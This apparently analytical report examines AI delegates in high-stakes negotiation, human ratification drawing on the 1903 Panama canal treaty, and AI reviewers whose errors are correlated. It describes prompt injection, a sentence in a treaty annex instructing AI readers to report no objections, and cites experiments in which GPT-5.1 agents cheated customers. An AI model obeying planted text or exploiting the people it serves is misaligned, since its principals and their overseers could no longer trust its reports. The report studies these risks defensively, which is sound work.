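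Shimizu and colleagues then tried learning each person's limits from examples. After 30–40 of a person's own decisions, a simple program predicted their other decisions with a median accuracy of about 79%, better than any combination of model and instructions they tested. But what it learned did not transfer between clothes and hotels, so decisions about ordinary bargains are unlikely to show what a group would accept in a bargain over a galaxy.

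### Two mandates that cannot both hold

If one side can gain by limiting its own options, so can the other, which is how the two AIs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example could both end up locked into demanding 60%.

Both sides may have had good reasons. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and each gets 30 if the talks fail. A cautious side can demand 40 and be sure of getting it. A side that demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, but only 30 if the other also demands 60. If *q* is the chance that the other side is cautious, demanding 60 is better on average when

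$$60q+30(1-q)>40$$

which is true whenever *q* is more than one in three. If each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will be cautious, both will demand 60 and both will end up with 30.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the original talks would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops ways to show that one game is better than another for everyone, even when each game could end in several ways.

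Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are one example. Another is simulated conflict, in which the parties make the same demands as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the demands clash. Suppose a real war would destroy 40 of the 100 units. With a simulated war, two equally strong sides would get 50 each instead of 30. If one side were three times as strong, they would get 75 and 25 instead of 45 and 15. The parties would have to agree on who would have won, but they could still disagree about what is fair.

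Even that could be difficult, because a realistic simulation would need each side's military secrets, and both sides would want to exaggerate their strength. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a more general method, in which each delegate's program includes rules for renegotiating if the original demands are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that this can leave each side at least as well off as if it had given in completely. In the example, each would get at least 40.

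As with surrogate goals, the biggest difficulty is that a side with less to lose from a clash might demand more. Each party would therefore want proof that the other's demand is no higher than it would have been without the scheme. Proving this would require checking what a delegate would have done in a situation that never happened. The parties might also disagree about which scheme to use.

Safe Pareto improvements also do not undo a weak delegate's concessions, so a group whose delegate was talked into demanding only 20 units can still end up with 20.

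A rigid mandate could even prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal that might limit further destruction. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

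Other mandates could include a similar exception for cases where the two sides' limits are incompatible. Surrogate goals may work only if the parties adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so the two sides should probably agree on how to handle a clash before either sets a floor.

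## Human ratification and the comprehension gap

Under ratification, the text a delegate negotiates doesn't bind the principal until the principal approves it. This gives people a chance to read the finished text and object to anything in it, including a clause nobody thought to forbid, whereas a program can enforce only the limits written down before the talks.

Human ratification works only if the ratifiers understand what they are approving. The comprehension gap is the difference between what a settlement does and what its ratifiers understand of it. A counterparty that has manipulated a delegate has a strong incentive to widen that gap, since it needs the ratifiers to approve the settlement.

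### From signature to binding treaty

States can agree that a delegate's signature binds them at once, but for important treaties they usually require each state to ratify later. A state that has signed such a treaty has no duty to ratify it, but under the Vienna Convention it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime, unless it has made clear that it will not join.

The canal treaty between Panama and the United States went through all these steps. According to Fordham University's *Convention Between the US And Panama (Panama Canal), 1903* (1903), the delegates signed on 18 November 1903 and Panama ratified two weeks later, on 2 December. The US Senate approved the treaty on 23 February 1904, and President Theodore Roosevelt ratified it on 25 February, fourteen weeks after the signing. The governments exchanged ratifications the next day.

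### How a reluctant ratifier changes the terms

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Delegates bargain with each other at the first level, and each side's legislators, interest groups or voters decide at the second whether to accept the result. A side's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would pass at home, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

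Suppose three siblings own the plot in the land sale, and the lowest prices they would accept are $60,000, $70,000 and $85,000. The buyer would still pay up to $100,000. If two siblings must agree, the lowest price that can pass is $70,000, and splitting the range between that and the buyer's limit evenly gives $85,000. If all three must agree, the lowest price is $85,000 and an even split gives $92,500. The siblings get more from the same delegate because their voting rule is stricter. But the stricter rule would also prevent a sale to a buyer who could pay only $80,000, which the two-sibling rule would allow.

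Negotiators use this openly. During talks on a new canal treaty in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. The disadvantage is that ratifiers may refuse to keep a promise that a delegate made in good faith, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one government or the other rejected.

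Disagreement within a group can make its win-set larger. Suppose 45% of a group would accept package A but not B, another 45% would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Either package could then pass with 55%. Putnam points out that this makes agreement easier. The larger win-set also helps a manipulative counterparty, which can steer the delegate towards the package it prefers and still have it ratified.

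Ratifiers usually have to accept or reject the text as it stands, because both sides must approve the same one. They therefore compare the deal with no deal, not with what a better delegate would have won. In the US–China example, even a legislature that understood everything would prefer 101 units to the race. Its vote would protect it only if rejection led to new talks, or if the other side expected it to refuse a bad offer out of principle. Many people do refuse such offers in ultimatum games, turning down less than about a fifth of the prize even though they then get nothing.

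### What people notice before they approve

Programmers now approve or refuse requests from AI systems many times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming assistant approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they came early in a session and about 5% when they came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

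Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default in place of human approval. The testers were also working on a practice project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People deciding their group's permanent share of the future would surely look more carefully. But anyone who read the dangerous command properly could have recognised it as dangerous, while a harmful treaty clause may look innocent even to a careful reader.

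Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the underlying problem as approval fatigue, in which people who are asked too often stop paying close attention. It reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the assistant not to ask again about certain commands. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval. People may be better at judging a whole plan than a long series of details, which would be encouraging for ratification, but a high rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

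Experts can defer to a machine even when they are concentrating. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Expertise helped a lot, but the experts still made many errors they would probably have avoided without the suggestion.

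Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he argued, the policies make faulty systems seem legitimate and let agencies shift the blame to the human overseer. He proposed requiring an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm. A principal could apply the same standard to the people who ratify its AI negotiator's bargains.

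Research on contracts is no more reassuring. In "The Biggest Lie on the Internet", Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Some 98% missed clauses that let the network share their data with the US National Security Agency and their employers, and take their first-born child as payment.

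Website users are usually sensible to skip the terms, because the terms rarely matter and users can't change them. Voters have a similar reason not to study a treaty. One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so a voter who spends a week studying the text gets almost none of the benefit. Legislators have more influence, but they have many other texts to read.

People may not learn from experience either, since they can get worse terms without noticing, as Anthropic found in Project Deal. Complexity makes this harder still. Putnam cites the political scientist Gilbert Winham's observation that complexity can strengthen a negotiator's position against the organisation he represents.

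### How Panama ratified the canal treaty

In January 1903, when Panama was still part of Colombia, the Colombian government agreed to a treaty leasing the United States a strip of land for a canal. The Colombian Senate rejected the treaty that August, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hay-Herrán Treaty*. Panamanian separatists declared independence in November, while American forces stopped Colombian troops from suppressing them. Roosevelt recognised the new government within days.

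Panama's delegate, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, was a Frenchman who had been an engineer on the failed French canal and had not lived in Panama for 17 years, according to Country Studies' *The 1903 Treaty and Qualified Independence*. American Heritage's *The Strange Affair Of The Taking Of The Panama Canal Zone* (2026) reports that he promised the rebels $100,000 and American protection, and demanded the post of minister in return. He was devoted to seeing the canal finished. According to Country Studies, he also represented the interests of the French company that would receive $40 million from the United States for its rights and property.

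Panama's provisional government sent two of its own people, Manuel Amador and Federico Boyd, to supervise Bunau-Varilla. They carried instructions for him to discuss every clause with them first and act strictly in agreement with them, according to the Panamá América newspaper column *Firma y ratificación del Tratado Hay-Bunau Varilla*. Bunau-Varilla knew they were coming. He told John Hay, the US secretary of state, "You have now before you a Frenchman," and urged him to settle the treaty before they arrived.

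On 15 November, Hay sent Bunau-Varilla a draft based on the Colombian treaty. Bunau-Varilla rewrote it to favour the United States even more, because he wanted a text that American senators would find irresistible.

| | Colombian treaty | Panamanian treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the strip | 10 kilometres | 10 miles (16 kilometres) |
| Duration | 100-year lease | Grant in perpetuity |
| Payment to the country | $10 million, plus $250,000 a year | The same |

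The new version also gave the United States all the powers it would have in the zone "if it were the sovereign". This is an extreme case of Putnam's argument. The delegate gave Washington whatever it might want because the ratifier there was hard to please and the one in Panama had not seen the text.

Hay and Bunau-Varilla signed the treaty at 6:40 p.m. on 18 November, while Amador and Boyd were on a train from New York. They reached Washington two hours later according to Panamá América, or four according to a passage quoted on a Dickinson College course blog (2019). Bunau-Varilla told Amador the news on the platform, and Amador nearly fainted. The official text (GovInfo, 1903) records that each delegate found the other's authority "in good and due form", but Panamá América argues that Bunau-Varilla had authority only for political and financial negotiations.

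Amador and Boyd refused to ratify, so on 24 November Bunau-Varilla put the treaty on a ship due to reach Panama on 1 December. On 26 November, before it arrived, the junta authorised him to tell the United States that it would ratify the treaty on receipt, and it did so on 2 December. The Junta de Gobierno Provisional's *Decreto Número 24 de 1903* (1903) gives the American guarantee of independence as one reason for ratifying and external security as the reason for acting so quickly.

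At least 21 municipal councils also sent their support. The documents William Buchanan forwarded to Washington in *Mr. Buchanan to Mr. Hay* show how little some councils knew. The council of Calobre approved "any action" the junta might take on the canal. Soná's council ratified the treaty "whatever be the terms or clauses that constitute the essence of this treaty". La Chorrera approved it while noting that no official notice had arrived. Three other councils repeated the junta's argument about external security almost word for word.

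The junta promised on 26 November to accept the treaty before seeing it, and several councils apparently approved it unseen. The junta probably did have the treaty when it formally ratified it on 2 December, because the ship was due the day before and the decree refers to a word-for-word copy. Historians who write that Panama approved the treaty without seeing it, as in the passage on the Dickinson blog, are therefore probably overstating the case if they mean the formal ratification. The original was in English, and neither it nor the decree shows whether anyone had translated it by 2 December, although it is often claimed that the junta had no Spanish translation. At best, the junta had about a day to study a permanent treaty that it had already promised to accept.

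More time might not have changed the vote, because Panama depended on American protection from Colombia, and General Rafael Reyes was on his way to Washington to offer Colombia's canal rights for free. Even so, the junta might have won better terms. Hay's draft, based on the 100-year Colombian lease, suggests that the United States would have accepted less than Bunau-Varilla gave it.

Ratification even fixed a weakness in the treaty. If Bunau-Varilla had exceeded his authority, Panama could have argued that his signature did not bind it, but that argument was much weaker once the junta had ratified the text. Green's criticism of human oversight applies here too, since a careless approval can make a bad decision harder to challenge.

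Panama spent decades disputing how much power it had given the United States in their 1903 canal treaty. In September 1977, Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, and President Jimmy Carter signed two treaties to replace it and guarantee the canal's neutrality. About two-thirds of Panamanian voters approved them in a plebiscite that October. The US Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one more than required, and Panama took over the canal at the end of 1999.

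Even then, the voters had not seen the final terms. After the plebiscite, the Senate added a condition allowing the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal. Torrijos accepted it without holding another vote.

### What gets through

Suppose delegates bring home 100 deals, of which 10 are exploitative, meaning here that they would leave the group worse off than no deal. The ratifiers reject 60% of the exploitative deals and 10% of the sound ones, so they approve 4 exploitative deals and 81 sound ones. The exploitative share falls from 10% of the deals proposed to 4.7% of those approved.

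To see how complexity changes this, suppose each exploitative deal contains one harmful clause. The ratifiers have time to examine 12 randomly chosen clauses, and always recognise the harmful one if they examine it. They therefore catch it 60% of the time in a text of 20 clauses, and less often in longer texts. The table assumes that they still reject 10% of sound deals.

| Clauses in the text | Exploitative deals caught | Exploitative deals approved | Sound deals approved | Exploitative share of approvals |
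|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 4 | 81 | 4.7% |
| 40 | 30% | 7 | 81 | 8.0% |
| 120 | 10% | 9 | 81 | 10.0% |
| 240 | 5% | 9.5 | 81 | 10.5% |

At 120 clauses, ratification no longer improves the mix of deals. At 240, it makes the mix slightly worse, because the ratifiers are more likely to reject a sound deal than an exploitative one.

Whether ratification is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 20 clauses, ratification blocks 6 exploitative deals and loses 9 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if an exploitative deal does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a sound one does good. With 240 clauses, the threshold rises to 18 times. A permanent settlement could easily be that harmful, so even a weak vote may be better than none. But if a group's ratifiers voted on 35 such bargains, with a 4% chance each time of approving an exploitative one, they would have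 about a 76% chance of approving at least one.

Harm that comes from two clauses in combination is much harder to find. One clause might give a council the power to define "sentient being", and another might protect only sentient beings. A reader who examines 12 clauses at random has a 35% chance of seeing both in a text of 20 clauses, and an 8.5% chance in a text of 40. Dividing the work doesn't solve the problem. Ten readers can cover a 120-clause text by taking 12 clauses each, but there is only about a 9% chance that the same reader gets both clauses of a harmful pair.

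A real counterparty would also choose carefully how to hide the clause. It could show thousands of drafts to AI simulations of the voters and use the one that raised the fewest objections.

### Helping ratifiers see more

The delegate shouldn't write the explanation that ratifiers rely on. If the other side has persuaded the delegate that a clause is harmless, the delegate will honestly describe it that way. An explanation from the other side is even less safe, as the chiefs at Waitangi found. A group could instead pay separate teams to argue for and against the text, and give them the full record of the talks. Other AI systems could help these teams, though they can have blind spots too.

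Clearer writing helps less than one might hope. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simplified privacy notices in 2016 and found little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. Treaties may be different, because voters also learn about them from campaigners, journalists and friends. Still, a two-page summary of a 240-clause settlement must omit most of it, and someone has to choose what to omit.

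Forethought suggests letting people enter some early deals only if they pass a fairly rigorous test of their understanding of the stakes. It acknowledges that people would disagree about how strict the test should be, and that a strict one would exclude many who wanted to take part. Excluding people this way from a public vote would be a serious injustice. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting.

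The group could test the process without taking away anyone's vote. It could ask a random sample of voters what the treaty would do in ten specific situations, and postpone the vote if most of them got the answers wrong. It could also give its legislators practice texts containing harmful clauses and count how many they found. If they found 6 out of 20, the group would know its ratifiers were closer to the second row of the table than to the first. But like hostile rehearsals for an AI delegate, the practice clauses would cover only tricks the testers had thought of.

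More time to reflect would have been valuable in Panama, where the junta had a day. The Claude Code experiment also suggests asking people to make fewer decisions at once. But at the 2% monthly risk of collapse in the earlier example, about 11% of all deals would collapse during a six-month review. Suppose the review raises the detection rate from 30% to 60%. The group would then approve about 3.5 exploitative deals instead of 7, and about 72 sound ones instead of 81. The review is worthwhile if the harm from an exploitative deal is more than about two and a half times the benefit of a sound one. If people only skim the text at the end of the six months, the group still loses deals to the delay but detects few additional exploitative ones.

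Voters could also decide on principles before anyone drafts the text. People who can't judge 240 clauses may still have firm views on whether to allow cruelty on distant planets, or on how much of their territory to give up. The delegate would then know which concessions it couldn't make, and reviewers could check the text against the principles. But Putnam warns that binding instructions can rule out agreements that both sides would have ratified.

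A vote on principles also doesn't guarantee support for the details. British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, but Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times in 2019. Conversely, people may treat the first vote as final, as Calobre's council did when it approved whatever the junta might decide. The group would need a second vote on the finished text.

Supermajorities can help a lot if voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of 100 legislators has a 40% chance of spotting an exploitative deal and votes against it only if they do. If ratification required a simple majority, they would block the deal less than 3% of the time. If 34 votes were enough to block it, as with treaties in the US Senate, they would do so about 91% of the time. If each legislator mistakenly opposed a sound deal only 10% of the time, the 34-vote rule would almost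 never block one.

Legislators' mistakes are rarely independent, because they read the same summaries and follow the same party leaders. If all 100 relied on one adviser with a 40% chance of spotting the problem, the deal would fail 40% of the time under either rule. Requiring a supermajority therefore helps only if ratifiers have separate sources of advice. It also lets a minority demand favours in return for its votes, which may be unrelated to the deal's merits.

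### When ratifiers refuse a good deal

All these measures make rejection more likely, and sometimes rejection is the worst outcome. Colombia's senators had reason to dislike the canal treaty, and some politicians in Bogotá had long expected better terms after the French company's rights expired in 1904. But Colombia lost Panama within three months of the senate's rejection of the treaty. In 1921, the United States agreed to pay Colombia $25 million in compensation. The senators may have misjudged the consequences of rejecting the treaty more than the treaty itself.

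That suggests explaining the consequences of a no vote as carefully as the treaty itself. But the explanation also gives a manipulator another chance to exaggerate the danger of refusing, and the junta in Panama heard about little except that danger. Ratifiers therefore need an independent estimate of what would follow rejection, including how likely the other side is to return with a better offer.

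Voters can sometimes win concessions by rejecting an agreement they do not understand. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008, and the most common reason they gave in a survey was that they did not know enough about it. European leaders then agreed that every country would keep a member on the European Commission, and gave Ireland assurances about tax, military neutrality and abortion. In October 2009, 16 months after the first vote, 67% of Irish voters approved the treaty.

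Ireland could safely refuse because the existing EU treaties stayed in force. A group in a race for control of the future might have no such fallback, and rejecting a deal out of fear could leave it with almost nothing. In that situation, voters who reject anything unfamiliar are as dangerous as those who approve everything.

Involving ratifiers earlier can reduce the risk. Congress refused to implement a tariff concession that American delegates had promised. Later, in 1974, it guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements and set up private-sector committees to advise the delegates during the talks. Before both sides build a package around a clause, advisers who follow the negotiation can warn that it will fail. They may also become attached to the deal, so they should not be the only people who judge it.

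The parties can also agree before the talks on what happens if one of them votes to reject the deal. They might promise to resume talks at least once and to suspend their race in the meantime. That would make it safer to reject a text that nobody has had time to understand. Like a deal to share the prize, such a pause would be easiest to agree on while the parties' odds of winning are still close to even.

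## Independent review of proposed deals by other AI systems

A settlement with 240 clauses contains 28,680 pairs of clauses. Human ratifiers can't compare every pair, which is one reason they are likely to miss a harm that two clauses cause together. An AI system could easily compare them all, so a principal might have one examine the draft before anyone votes on it.

### How a review would work

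Before the talks, the principal writes down its aims, what it expects to happen if there is no deal, and anything it refuses to give up. It sends this statement directly to the reviewer, because a manipulated delegate might pass on a distorted version. When the talks end, the reviewer receives the complete draft, including any annexes and any code that will enforce it, but not the negotiators' messages or the delegate's explanation of the terms.

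The reviewer then makes the best case it can against signing, describing situations in which the deal would turn out badly and naming the clauses responsible. An AI may suit this job better than a person. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people assigned to play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, while an AI in that role has improved group decisions under some conditions.

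Next, the reviewer lists what each side gives up compared with no deal. In 1903, a reviewer could have compared Panama's canal treaty with the Colombian one and told Panama's junta within minutes that it was granting a wider strip of land, forever, for the same money.

If a reviewer always argues against signing, its opposition alone doesn't help the ratifiers judge a deal. The reviewer should therefore also say which objections it considers serious and how likely the deal is to be worse than no deal. Its report goes directly to the ratifiers. The delegate can reply in writing but can't edit the report or talk to the reviewer.

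Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on a negotiated settlement. The closest research is on scalable oversight, which helps people or weaker AI systems check the work of stronger ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments with code, puzzles and factual questions.

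### Keeping the reviewer away from the talks

In the newsroom shop, a reviewer shown only the company's real rules and the proposal to give everything away could not have been fooled by the forged board minutes, because it would never have seen them. A counterparty also cannot wear down a reviewer it has no contact with, as one reporter wore down the shopkeeper over 140 messages.

Experiments show that one-sided advice can mislead people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an AI adviser argued for one answer. Their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% overall, and from 63.4% to 55.9% among those who began with mainstream scientific views. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human advisers, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured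 the relevant evidence. These studies did not compare an isolated reviewer with one that had read the negotiations, so they are only indirect evidence for isolating the reviewer.

An isolated reviewer may object to an odd clause because it doesn't know that the negotiators had a good reason to include it. Another reviewer could read the full record after the isolated one has filed its report.

The counterparty helped write the draft, so it can still contain text meant to persuade the reviewer. For example, a sentence buried in an annex might instruct any AI reading the draft to report no objections. Some entrants in the MIT competition used the same technique, prompt injection, and Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* identifies it as a way for people to abuse AI systems that help groups reach decisions. Forethought suggests that letting everyone see the submissions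 may be enough protection in that setting, because people could search them for such tricks.

Planted text would be harder to detect if it were worded more mildly. For example, a preamble could include the ordinary treaty statement that both sides regard clause 14 as a technical formality. The principal could have a separate system reduce the draft to a list of rights and duties, and show the reviewer only that list. But the planted text might mislead the system that makes the list.

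An isolated reviewer also can't tell from the draft whether the counterparty is "conceding" something it had always planned to do. Forethought sketches an AI auditor that could help. The auditor would examine one side's confidential records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, and report whether it had good access and whether anyone had tried to distort its conclusions. It would then delete the records. Forethought considers this technically difficult, since the most useful versions may need very high reliability.

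### What experiments on critics and debate have found

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Early experiments gave mixed results, with debate helping most when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, and less when the judge could read everything. Ratifiers can read the whole treaty, so the weaker results are more relevant to them.

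*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format much like the review described above. One AI solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. That is encouraging for an isolated reviewer, which files one report and doesn't argue.

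In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising errors, and it did not help. The judges in those pairings also checked the solutions much less once the critic had given its opinion, and relied on that opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a reviewer is useful only if it finds flaws that the ratifiers would miss and they check its objections themselves.

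*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 clearly helped people choose the correct statement, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though that is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

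When group members read the debate and then voted separately, the accuracy of their majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also gave panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges opposing background beliefs and made them agree on one answer. When two of the three had the correct belief, the discussion cut the panel's accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. If a principal uses several reviewers, the reviewers should report separately instead of agreeing on a joint report.

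### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a principal uses three AI reviewers, each of which misses 20% of bad deals. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same bad deal is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 15% of bad deals contain a flaw that none of the three can see. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 5.9% of the other bad deals. The chance that all three miss a bad deal is then

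$$0.15+0.85\times 0.059^3\approx 0.15$$

Out of 1,000 bad deals, 150 get past all three reviewers instead of 8. Even with 100 more reviewers that have the same blind spot, 150 would still get through.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that flaws appear at random. A counterparty with copies of the three reviewers could search for a flaw that none of them notices and use it every time.

### How much AI models' mistakes overlap

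Copies of one model share the same flaws, whether they serve as delegates or reviewers, and different models also share many flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did highly accurate models from different developers.

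*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were more accurate, but a weaker link remained after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. A reviewer that resembles the delegate may be similarly too generous to the delegate's draft.

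More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

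$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8.

In the worked example, the shared blind spot produces a correlation of about 0.71 between the reviewers' errors. If the correlation were 0.56 instead and came entirely from one blind spot, that blind spot would cover about 12% of bad deals. The assumed 15% is therefore not far-fetched, although choosing between two responses is very different from reviewing a treaty.

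*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of reviewers aren't enough to work out how often all the reviewers fail at once. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 bad deals out of 100, and each pair has 5 misses in common. If those are the same 5 deals for every pair, 5 get past all three reviewers, but if they are a different 5 for each pair, none do. Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found 17 problems (5.2%) that none of them solved, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs predicted.

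Agreement among many reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also found that strong models tended to fail together on medical questions, and with high confidence.

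Answering legal questions is closer to reviewing a treaty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Still, a lone reviewer that objects to a clause also gives its reasons, which ratifiers can check against the text. They would lose that advantage if they only counted votes.

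### Where independence could come from

Using reviewers from different developers helps less than one would expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of decision models, another kind of AI judge.

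Smaller, less capable models add more variety to a review panel. The correlation between leading models and small open models was 0.07, and when Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of effective judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). Kohli's human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so at least one reviewer should probably be a person or a team of people, who would also add variety.

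Different reviewers can still share bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that a panel of any size can depend on a single source of error if all its members read the same corrupted data. Adding members does not fix this if the number of approvals needed stays the same. In a bargain over star systems, three reviewers might all rely on one survey of which systems are valuable, and the counterparty would only have to falsify that survey to mislead them all. Each reviewer should get its facts from a separate source where possible. The principal's statement of aims is harder to duplicate, and a mistake in it would mislead every reviewer.

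Incentives also matter. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers who couldn't tell which treatment they needed. With no instructions about whose interests to serve, the experts tried to cheat customers when they could. Telling them to care about fairness or everyone's total benefit almost eliminated cheating in one-off encounters. Making them liable for solving the customer's problem led every customer to take part, although experts could still overcharge. Customers mostly looked at prices and ignored what the experts stood to gain.

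A company that supplies a reviewer should therefore not earn more when the deal goes through or also supply the delegate. Making the company liable for missed flaws would encourage careful review, but after a permanent settlement the penalty might come too late to help anyone. The principal could instead plant flaws in practice drafts and pay the company according to how many its system finds.

### The cost of false alarms

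Suppose again that delegates return with 100 proposed deals, 10 of which are exploitative. Each reviewer misses 20% of the exploitative deals and wrongly raises a serious objection to 10% of the sound ones. The table compares three rules for blocking a deal, assuming that the reviewers' false alarms are independent of one another.

| Rule for blocking a deal | Exploitative deals caught, unrelated misses | Exploitative deals caught, 15% blind spot | Sound deals blocked |
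|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Any of three reviewers objects | 9.9 | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| At least two of three object | 9.0 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, letting any one reviewer block a deal catches nearly every exploitative deal. When the reviewers share the blind spot, this rule catches hardly any more exploitative deals than requiring two objections, and it blocks about ten times as many sound ones. A principal whose reviewers are all alike therefore gains little protection by giving each of them a veto.

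In these numbers, every serious objection counts as a vote. If ratifiers investigate objections instead, a false alarm takes up their time but need not end the deal. But a reviewer that raises 60 objections to every draft would soon exhaust them. Elasky and colleagues' best critics did not make judges reject more correct solutions, but those solutions had checkable answers. Earlier research found that AI critics sometimes invented problems, and in a bargain over values it will often be unclear whether a problem is real.

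### Who reviews the reviewer

Another AI could check the reviewer, but it might have the same blind spots, as the supervisor in the newsroom shop did. Eventually, people have to test the reviewers against known flaws.

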